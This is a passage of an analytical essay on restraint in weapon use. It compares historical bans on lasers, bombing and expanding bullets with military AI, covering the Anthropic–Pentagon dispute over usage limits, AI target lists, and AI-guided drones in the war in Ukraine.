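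*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020) describes a dispute over what the ban on blinding lasers should prohibit. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, so that accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder would not violate the ban. The American view prevailed, and armies kept nearly every laser they had a use for. Few of them expected blinding lasers to be very useful, so low utility explains the ban about as well as revulsion does. Still, the case shows that a ban can single out one use of a versatile technology, at least when that use needs its own equipment and causes an injury that everyone recognises.

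Aircraft turned out differently. The Hague conference of 1899, which also renounced gas shells, banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Bombing from balloons was inaccurate, but the delegates expected better airships soon, so they set a time limit. By 1907, when the ban came up for renewal, France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and no longer wanted it. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now supported an extension, because it feared that air power would threaten its supremacy at sea. An aeroplane was first used successfully for bombing in 1911, during a war between Italy and Turkey, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

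In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing to terrorise civilians, which the major powers never adopted. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some delegates objected that a ban would mean little while countries kept civil aircraft that could also drop bombs. This objection is stronger against a ban on a military use of AI, because software usually takes less work to adapt than an airliner.

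Acting early helped in both cases, because no army yet depended on the weapon. It also made campaigning harder, since there were no victims and governments could dismiss the danger as imaginary. The laser ban was well timed because the weapon was already on sale but hardly anyone had bought it. Governments agreed to the balloon ban before anyone knew how useful aircraft would be in war, and it lapsed once they recognized that usefulness.

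A weapon's usefulness can increase support for a ban, since states may want to deny the weapon to a rival. In 1899 other delegations readily condemned the expanding or "dum-dum" bullet, partly because they thought the ban would mainly affect Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban out of concern for its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet. Britain's acceptance is better evidence of stigma than the laser ban, because Britain gave up a weapon it valued.

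The early rules on bombing failed, but they had some effect. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France justified the raid by saying that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the jurists' 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. Governments did not agree on general rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, and those rules restrict what an aircraft may attack, whatever kind of aircraft it is.

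Blinding lasers had little military value and were easy to tell apart from other lasers, whereas bombers were valuable and hard to separate from the rest of aviation. We cannot tell from these two cases alone which difference mattered more. Most military uses of AI resemble bombers in both respects.

### What armed forces use AI for

Some of the best public evidence of how widely an army uses AI comes from a lawsuit between the American government and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Claude is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can write, answer questions and, if connected to other software, carry out tasks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms of use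 for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds modelling, simulation and operational planning to the list in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

The same technology has many civilian users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and in July of that year Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude in its contracts in March 2026, Amodei said that the vast majority of the company's customers were unaffected. Poison gas never had a comparable civilian customer base. A government that restricted AI as it restricts nerve agents would deprive its own hospitals, banks and tax offices of a tool they use.

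No single supplier controls the technology. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and later that week the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI, a main competitor. According to Fox News, the US military also confirmed in 2026 that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, and said that people made the final decisions.

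All this shows that the software has been adopted, which is weaker evidence of military gain than it looks. That gain, G in the decision rule, is the improvement over the best alternative. Measuring it would require comparing a planning staff that has the software with an equally good staff that does not. The praise for Claude comes mostly from the company that sells it and the officials who bought it. The court also accepted that such models make mistaken judgements, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

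The gap between how widely militaries use AI and how well it is proven to work is probably smallest in logistics, where they can soon check a forecast of how many fuel pumps a brigade will need, and a mistake only means an idle truck. Planning is harder to assess, because a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. In targeting, mistakes kill people and may go undiscovered. Supporters of autonomous weapons claim that the weapons need fewer operators, hit more accurately, work without a radio link and react faster than a person. The war in Ukraine has begun to test some of these claims.

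Governments' beliefs about AI's military value are clearer than its actual value. The Department of Defense banned Claude in 2026 but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban, partly because it didn't want judges to manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A government decides whether to hold back a weapon based on how valuable it believes the weapon is, even if that belief is wrong, as air forces' beliefs about bombing often were.

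### Predictions for AI

If low utility restrains governments, they should hold back only where AI adds little or makes too many mistakes, and the restraint should fade as the systems improve. If stigma restrains them, they should hold back where a use is both distinct from other uses and repugnant in itself. A prudent tradition can restrain them only if they fear setting a precedent and have a record of restraint they do not want to spoil. Each cell in the table gives the restraint we should expect if the corresponding explanation is right.

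| Use of AI | Low utility | Stigma | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and maintenance | None | None | None |
| Intelligence analysis | None | None, except for spying on a state's own citizens | None |
| Operational planning | Some, if the plans are no better than a staff's own | None | None |
| Cyber operations | None where AI finds weaknesses faster | Little, because an attack by AI looks like any other | Little, because there is hardly any record of restraint |
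| Target lists that a person approves | Some, if errors waste strikes | Weak, because a person still decides | Weak, because the practice is new |
| Autonomous weapons | Strong until they are reliable, then none | Strong, if people see killing by machine as a separate wrong | Weak, because the record is short |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Strong, if a person can decide in time | Strong | Strong, because of the record of non-use since 1945 |

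The two explanations make the same predictions about logistics, so widespread use of AI there tells us nothing about stigma. Their predictions about nuclear launch also match, at least if a person has time to decide. Autonomous weapons are the best test, because the predictions differ more as the weapons improve. If armies refrain only while the weapons are unreliable, low utility was the cause. But low utility can't explain why armies would still refrain from using weapons that their own tests show to be more accurate than soldiers.

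Deterrence should restrain few of these uses, because an enemy usually cannot tell that software helped to write a plan and so has no reason to retaliate for it. The difficulty of detection also protects a government from disgrace. Rosert and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one. If there is only a 1-in-5 chance that anyone will prove how a drone chose its target, a government that expects to lose 30 points from exposure will count an expected loss of only 6 points when it decides whether to use the drone.

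### The number of users

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how many governments can use it. Suppose that every capable government has a 5% chance of breaking a rule of restraint in the next ten years, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* governments breaks the rule is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. (The 5% is invented.)

| Capable governments | Chance that at least one breaks the rule |
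|---|---|
| 9 | 37% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Each of the 100 governments is as restrained as each of the nine. To bring the risk back to 37%, each one's chance of breaking the rule would have to fall to about one eleventh of what it was, or under half a percent.

A large number of users also weakens the motive for prudence, because a government has little reason to protect a precedent that someone else will almost certainly set. In the example of the underground command post, P was 20 points, from a 1-in-20 chance that someone would follow the government's example and make it lose 400 points. Suppose instead that 99 other governments could inflict this loss, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so whatever the first government does. The chance that all 99 hold back is only 0.6%, so the first government's restraint can save it at most 0.6% of 400 points, or about 2.5.

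Real governments do not decide independently or face equal temptation, and most are not at war. One violation also does not end a norm. Several governments have used poison gas since 1925, and nearly all of them felt obliged to deny it or make excuses. The arithmetic is a reason to doubt that a technology held by a hundred governments will go completely unused, but a stigma that makes violations rarer can survive a few of them.

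### The campaign against "killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the most sustained attempt so far to stigmatise a military use of AI. Non-governmental organisations formed it in October 2012 and modelled it on the landmine campaign. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and 30 CCW member states supported its call for a ban. Rosert and Sauer credit it with getting autonomous weapons onto the United Nations' agenda, but they think it imitated its predecessors too closely. Sauer himself belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign.

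One argument that autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatize is that autonomy is something a weapon does, whereas a landmine is a kind of object. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a crew may switch it on for one task and off for the next. Campaigners therefore have trouble drawing the clear line between good and bad weapons that a stigma needs. Mines take off limbs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, but an autonomous weapon kills with ordinary bullets and explosives, so it leaves no characteristic wound for campaigners to photograph.

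The legal case is also less clear. Campaigners argued that machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which would make the weapons unlawful like other indiscriminate weapons. Rosert and Sauer reply that better technology might make this argument obsolete. They recommend arguing instead that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. They also want campaigners to demand a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and to press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they think its rules allow.

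Later research casts doubt on the advice about dignity. Rosert and Sauer expected arguments about dignity to provoke a stronger gut reaction from the public, but the Americans surveyed for *Algorithmic Aversion?* seemed to object more to errors than to the loss of dignity. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between an argument about errors, which persuades more people now but could fail as the technology improves, and one about dignity, which will last but persuades fewer.

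Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, go further and argue that strongly stigmatising autonomous weapons was itself a mistake. They think campaigners expected a ban to follow as they won more supporters and made the danger sound steadily worse. But autonomous weapons are complicated, and campaigners simplified them with the help of science fiction, above all *The Terminator*, which made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole proposal. Solovyeva and Hynek suggest a more technical debate among experts, aimed at a modest agreement that most states could accept.

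Solovyeva and Hynek are right that autonomous weapons are hard to define. They classify weapons by how much of an attack the weapon carries out itself, and by whether it follows a fixed script or can learn and adapt. A landmine goes off without an operator but follows a very simple script. The Israeli Harpy drone can circle for hours before it finds a radar and dives into it. Solovyeva and Hynek do not count it as an autonomous weapon, because it follows a script and attacks equipment rather than people, but Rosert and Sauer call it fully autonomous. If scholars who sympathise with the campaign's aims cannot agree about a weapon that already exists, diplomats who want to delay a treaty can easily prolong the debate over definitions.

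The evidence that stigma backfired is weaker. Solovyeva and Hynek write that the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers each took much less than a decade. But the laser ban came nine years after Sweden and Switzerland proposed it, and diplomats had first discussed the weapons in the 1970s. A comprehensive ban on chemical weapons came 94 years after the first Hague declaration, so ten years without a treaty does not show that a stigma has failed.

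Governments may also have refused a ban because they wanted the weapons, in which case no choice of words would have persuaded them. The landmine campaign is usually counted as a success, yet it failed to persuade the United States, Russia or China. To show that the "killer robots" language hurt the campaign for a ban, we would need to find a government that rejected a ban because of that language and would have accepted a calmer proposal.

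The campaign has also changed in the direction its critics wanted. It now speaks of "autonomous" rather than "fully autonomous" weapons, and defines them as systems in which sensors, not a person, determine exactly what to attack and when. By 2019 it had begun to call for a duty of human control. The term "killer robots" makes the subject sound futuristic, but blinding lasers also sounded futuristic until companies started selling them.

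### Target lists that a person approves

Military software can search intercepted calls, satellite images and other records for people or buildings that look like targets, and give an officer a list to approve. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on each attack. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, respondents were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets than AI that destroys them on its own. But the amount of control that approval gives the officer can vary widely.

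Four officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets, which gives them 2,400 minutes. The software proposes 200 targets a day, and 10% of them are wrong. With 12 minutes for each target, the officers catch 80% of the errors and approve four wrong targets. A faster version of the software proposes 2,400 targets a day with the same error rate. The officers now have one minute for each target and catch only 20% of the errors, so they approve 192 wrong targets. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 2% to 8%, even though the software is no less accurate and a person still approves every attack.

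Human control means a real ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force. With one minute for each target, the officers still approve the attacks but can hardly understand them. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this system, but the duty of human control that Rosert and Sauer recommend might, depending on how strictly governments defined it. Inspectors would then have to find out how long officers spent on each target, and armies are unlikely to tell them willingly.

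None of the three explanations predicts much restraint here. The target lists are useful to any air force that has more bombs than targets, and they have no long record of non-use. Stigma has little to attach to, because the aircraft, the bomb and the officer are all familiar, and an observer on the ground cannot tell whether a person or a program first proposed the building as a target. An air force would hold back because of low utility only if it discovered the errors in the lists and cared about the wasted bombs.

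Disgrace is more likely to come from the results of using AI than from the technology itself. The survey experiments on drones found that support for a strike fell when people read about civilian deaths, and 192 wrong targets a day would be hard to hide for long. The restraint would then come from the older norm against attacking civilians, as it eventually did in the law on bombing. That norm can restrain the use of target lists even if AI carries no stigma, but it may not do so until outsiders have counted the deaths.

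### A developer's limits on military use

A government usually decides whether to use a weapon it owns, but a private AI company may try to rule out some uses in advance by contract. Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly what the department did with the model.

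In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

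Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. The department still kept negotiating and said the two sides were "very close".

The courts have since divided. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and set aside a designation made under one procurement law. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have forced it to accept the limits. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to its product,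 not its motives. The majority thought that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating it. The dissenting judge thought that the law did not cover a contractor who enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would rehear the case.

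The government has a reasonable argument that does not depend on wanting autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that commanders cannot plan confidently if the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful uses. Most people would also prefer that elected governments, not companies, decide how a country fights. On the other side, an open letter reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* points out that the government's power to exclude suppliers exists to keep out foreign adversaries. A department that dislikes a contract can decline to sign it.

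Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, a moral objection that better technology would not answer. The company objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. It had offered to work with the department on making such weapons more reliable, according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. Someone who regarded these weapons as taboo would not offer to improve them. Anthropic's restraint on autonomous weapons is therefore closer to the low-utility explanation, with concern for civilians added, and its stated reason would disappear if the models became reliable enough.

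The department's behaviour is only weak evidence that autonomous weapons carry little stigma in Washington. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a mission, so accepting them would apparently have had little effect on operations. A government that feared being associated with killer robots would probably not have started a public fight over a clause on autonomous weapons. But Hegseth's remark about a veto suggests that he cared mainly about who decides, and he might have fought just as hard over a clause on logistics.

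The case is better evidence of what a developer can lose by showing restraint. In the decision rule, disgrace falls on whoever uses the weapon. Here the government publicly condemned the company that refused to allow a use of its technology, and CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Retired officers, Catholic theologians, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity did file briefs supporting Anthropic. But other developers will also have noticed the ruling, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements.

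The arithmetic of many users also applies to sellers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies can supply a suitable model and each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use. There is still a 67% chance that at least one will agree. One company's refusal then affects the army's choice of model more than how the army uses it. Amodei has called for regulation that would cover every leading American AI company, which would address this problem inside the United States but not with suppliers elsewhere.

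## Autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over autonomous weapons, although the company knew of no mission that had yet required them. In Ukraine the demand is immediate, and the software is much simpler than a large language model. It picks out a vehicle in a camera image and steers a small drone into it. Both armies want this software largely because of radio jamming.

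### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

The most common strike drone of the war is the *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft with an explosive charge. The pilot watches video from its camera and flies it into the target. Both the pilot's commands and the video are sent by radio. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, said that Ukraine would make over 7 million of these drones in 2026.

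A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry a pilot's commands to a drone. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone becomes easier to jam as it nears a defended target. When it is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the noise it receives is 10,000 times as strong as the commands. Hills and trees may also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends to strike. In 2024 The Christian Science Monitor reported that jammers, which had once protected only the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. A Ukrainian official said that most units' hit rates had fallen to 30–50%, and new pilots' to as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming.

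The link therefore tends to fail just before impact, so the software only has to complete an attack the pilot has begun. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the TFL-1, a guidance unit from Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. The pilot aimed the drone at an old car on a dirt road until a red flash showed that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the moving car by itself.

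A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters that without AI guidance, his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). If a drone needs no radio link, the enemy also has no signal to trace back to its operator.

### Navigation, tracking and selection

Articles about "AI drones" often run together three functions that leave very different decisions to a person.

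| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keeps the drone on course without radio, for example by recognising landmarks | The destination and the target |
| Tracking | Follows a target that the pilot has marked and steers into it | Which target to attack |
| Selection | Searches an area and attacks an object of a type it can recognise | The area and the type of target |

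A weapon is autonomous in the strict sense only if it chooses and attacks targets without further human intervention. Ukrainian sources apply the word more loosely, to almost any uncrewed machine with some automatic functions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control.

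### What Ukraine uses

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown since. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The ministry gave no starting number, so the total could still be small.

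The reported gains from guidance are impressive, but the figures come mostly from people who make or use the drones. CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, says that guidance raises the hit rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also says that success becomes three to four times as likely, which fits those figures only if the unguided rate was close to 20%. Ukrainian forces were content with a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module raises hit rates two to five times. The company says the module costs from $150 and adds 10–20% to the price of a drone.

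Even the lower end of that claim would make guidance well worth its cost. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $6,700. A $150 module that doubled the hit rate would cut the cost per hit to about $3,800, and one that raised it to 75% would cut the cost to about $1,500. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate to just over 17%. Guidance also reduces the need for skilled labour. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with such features in half an hour to a day.

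The ministry's September trial gives a better measure than the manufacturers' claims. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target twice in three attempts. A drone with a true hit rate of 70% would pass about 78% of the time, so the result is roughly what we would expect if CSIS's figures were right. But the published rules mention no jamming, decoys or bystanders, and three attempts per company is a very small sample.

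In all these tests, a pilot could choose the target. It is less clear who chooses for the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres and software that can detect, track and attack targets. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used that many in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. It is unclear from these accounts whether an operator marks each truck on a screen for the drone to track or the drone finds trucks itself. If it finds them itself, Ukraine is already using thousands of autonomous weapons.

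In one reported Ukrainian test, no human chose the targets. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked anything they detected in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

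### What Russia uses

Russia seems to have gone further with target selection. Ukrainian analysts who examined a Russian drone called the V2U found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) adds that the versions they recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control. The wreckage shows the drone's capabilities, but it doesn't establish whether a V2U chose its own target on a given flight, since a drone without a radio might fly to programmed coordinates.

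The best-documented case is an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation, relayed by Hindustan Times, found that Russian operators had launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers, which retail from $249, inside two of them. The computers were unencrypted, so specialists could read which objects the software had been trained to attack. One drone, probably heading for propane tanks, missed and exploded against an apartment building. The attack killed three civilians.

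Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. In early 2025 she had told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. A weapons expert writing in Salon is more cautious about Zaporizhzhia, because people picked the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. They disagree about whether the station was the target or the area where the software searched for one. The investigators and officials were Ukrainian, so they had an interest in the result, though code on a captured computer is unusually strong evidence.

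The drone missed its apparent target, as piloted drones sometimes do, so the deaths do not prove that the software chose a bad target. But a pilot with a working video link might have seen the people sheltering by the wall and steered the drone away.

Nobody outside the two armies has reliable totals for AI-guided drones, but Salon judges that they make up only a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used.

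### Limits on usefulness

How much autonomy helps a military depends on the best alternative, which for short flights is often a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies. Jamming cannot block this link, so the pilot can see the drone's video until impact. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale. But the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, so onboard guidance helps Ukraine less in attacks on a trench two kilometres away than in attacks on a road 100 kilometres behind the front. Another alternative is a mesh network, in which drones relay one another's signals. Russia has used these networks too, and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026.

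Some soldiers still distrust the software. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. He expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. The ministry's trial used moving vehicles as targets, so the technology may have improved since Bohdan's comments, but his complaint helps explain why pilots might prefer fibre-optic drones when the target is within the cable's reach.

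Recognition errors are a more serious problem if the software selects the target. The analyst Rob Lee, quoted in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), said in December 2026 that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors. These errors matter more where most vehicles are civilian. Suppose, for illustration, that software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. Near the front, where 90 trucks in 100 are military, it would pick out an average of 81 military trucks and 0.5 civilian ones. Far behind the front, where only 10 trucks in 100 are military, it would pick out 9 military trucks and 4.5 civilian ones, so a third of its targets would be civilian. Software selection is most useful far from the operator, where an army is also most likely to kill civilians with it.

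Decoys cause a different kind of error. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect camouflaged targets and distinguish dummies that fool the human eye, but its developers must keep supplying new battlefield images as the enemy changes its methods. Money and computing power are smaller obstacles. A program that recognises a single class of object runs on a cheap consumer computer, and Ukrainian firms train small models for inexpensive chips. Such a program may recognise a truck without being able to detect whether its driver is surrendering.

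The impressive hit rates are mainly evidence that drones can guide themselves to a target once it has been chosen. They are little evidence of how well drones choose targets. Nobody knows how the quadcopters in the "Terminator" test compared with human pilots. Such drones might also attack friendly troops.

### Has the war overtaken regulation?

Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to. He said machines decide in microseconds, while people take minutes, hours or even days. If Ukraine loses, he added, "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI." He has a financial interest because he sells the technology, but his country is also under attack, and many Ukrainians without that interest would presumably agree.

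His point about speed is weaker than his point about survival. A pilot can mark a truck in seconds, and in most of these cases the problem was a broken radio link. Speed matters more against incoming drones, but Ukraine already has a way to intercept them that keeps a person involved. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), an operator locks an interceptor onto a Russian attack drone and the interceptor flies on alone. The appeal to survival, taken literally, would also permit poison gas, so it cannot by itself show that autonomous weapons should be exempt from restrictions.

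Others argue that diplomats have fallen too far behind to matter. Volpi Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls it "magical thinking" to expect great powers to give up technology that serves their interests. He quotes Michael Horowitz's warning that negotiations may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, argues instead that the war's daily casualties make rules more urgent, and that governments have many options between a complete ban and no rules.

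One such option is to require a person to choose each target. Most documented use already meets this requirement, so armies could keep the navigation and tracking that have proved useful. This is a good argument against the claim that battlefield need has made all restrictions unrealistic. The rule would hinder Ukraine only in strikes where the link fails before an operator can see the target, which may include many Hornet strikes.

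The ICRC has instead proposed prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The prohibition would cover the "Terminator" test. A drone that looks only for armoured vehicles might be allowed under restrictions, even though it would kill the crew.

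Either line would be hard to enforce because, as Rosert and Sauer pointed out, an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely operated one. Investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone was looking for because its computer was unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to keep Russia from copying it, which would also keep inspectors from reading it. Governments that promised to keep a person in charge could easily hide violations and would struggle to prove that they had complied.

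### Norms that grow out of practice

Tannenwald and Price describe norms that developed through public argument at conferences and in campaigns. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms also develop through practice, as people build, test and use weapons. They distinguish *fundamental norms*, which concern what is morally right, from *procedural norms*, which concern organisational benefits such as efficiency. A procedural norm can change the content of a fundamental one. For example, everyone may agree that people must control the use of force, while armies' routines determine how much time and information those people get. Soldiers are then used to a weak version of human control by the time diplomats define it. Bode and Huelss warned that this could make new binding rules harder to agree on.

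Bode later gave the example of air defence, where she said an operator sometimes has as little as ten seconds to accept or reject a target the system proposes, which is hardly enough time to check it independently (Ruigrok, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*).

The war in Ukraine supports part of their argument. The Ukrainian defence ministry's trial rewarded drones for hitting a vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls, and the published criteria did not include how well the pilot understood what he was attacking. The ministry says it follows ethical principles because a human decides whether to use AI. This standard is much weaker than requiring a human to choose each target, since a Russian crew that launches a V2U towards a town also meets it. The argument holds even if Ukrainian officials did not intend to lower the standard. Russia also judges AI tools by their effectiveness,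 testing available ones in combat and expanding the use of those that work, according to Bondar's research as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

But practice can also strengthen human control. Thousands of pilots have learned to mark a target before the software takes over, and diplomats could turn that habit into a rule. Bode and Huelss worried about practices that develop out of public view, but Ukraine's ministry publishes its trials and manufacturers invite reporters to theirs. The effect of battlefield practice on law is also uncertain. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal status they left open. We cannot tell whether battlefield practice, the consensus rule or rivalry between the great powers kept them from going further.

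A more basic difficulty is that frequent use shows only that soldiers find a weapon useful. Showing that a norm has changed would take evidence that soldiers also consider the weapon proper, or that its critics now have to justify themselves. In September 2026 the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media asked whether ethics is a luxury for a country at war, in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* People would be unlikely to ask that question if the weapons had already become normal.

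### The predictions and the record

The low-utility explanation predicted that armies would hold back from using autonomous weapons only while they were unreliable. The spread of onboard guidance follows this pattern closely. In June 2025, Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War still judged, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, that AI had not yet transformed the battlefield. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread among short-range FPV drones from 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026. But this is only weak evidence against the stigma explanation, which predicted restraint about killing by machine and hardly applies to a drone that finishes an attack on a target a pilot chose.

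The real test is whether machines select the targets, and both explanations predicted restraint there, so Ukraine's restraint does not favor either. CSIS says full autonomy had not arrived by early 2025 mainly because the technology was not good enough, which supports low utility. The commander who said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems also spoke of humanitarian law and care for civilians, which supports a norm. But he was speaking in public, and there is no Ukrainian equivalent of the secret minutes in which Eisenhower complained about the nuclear "tabu".

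Autonomous weapons seem to carry some stigma, judging by how people talk about them, but less than poison gas does. Azhnyuk insists that his drones are not killer robots, much as American officials insisted that drone strikes were not assassinations. But Kokhanovskyi openly described a test in which machines chose and killed people, whereas governments that used poison gas mostly denied it.

A prudent tradition of non-use had little effect, as the short record of restraint suggested it would. Azhnyuk's reasoning shows that the fear of setting a precedent does little to restrain a country whose enemy already has the weapon. Deterrence also had little effect. Neither army seems to have held back for fear that the other would reply with autonomous drones, and each has treated the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

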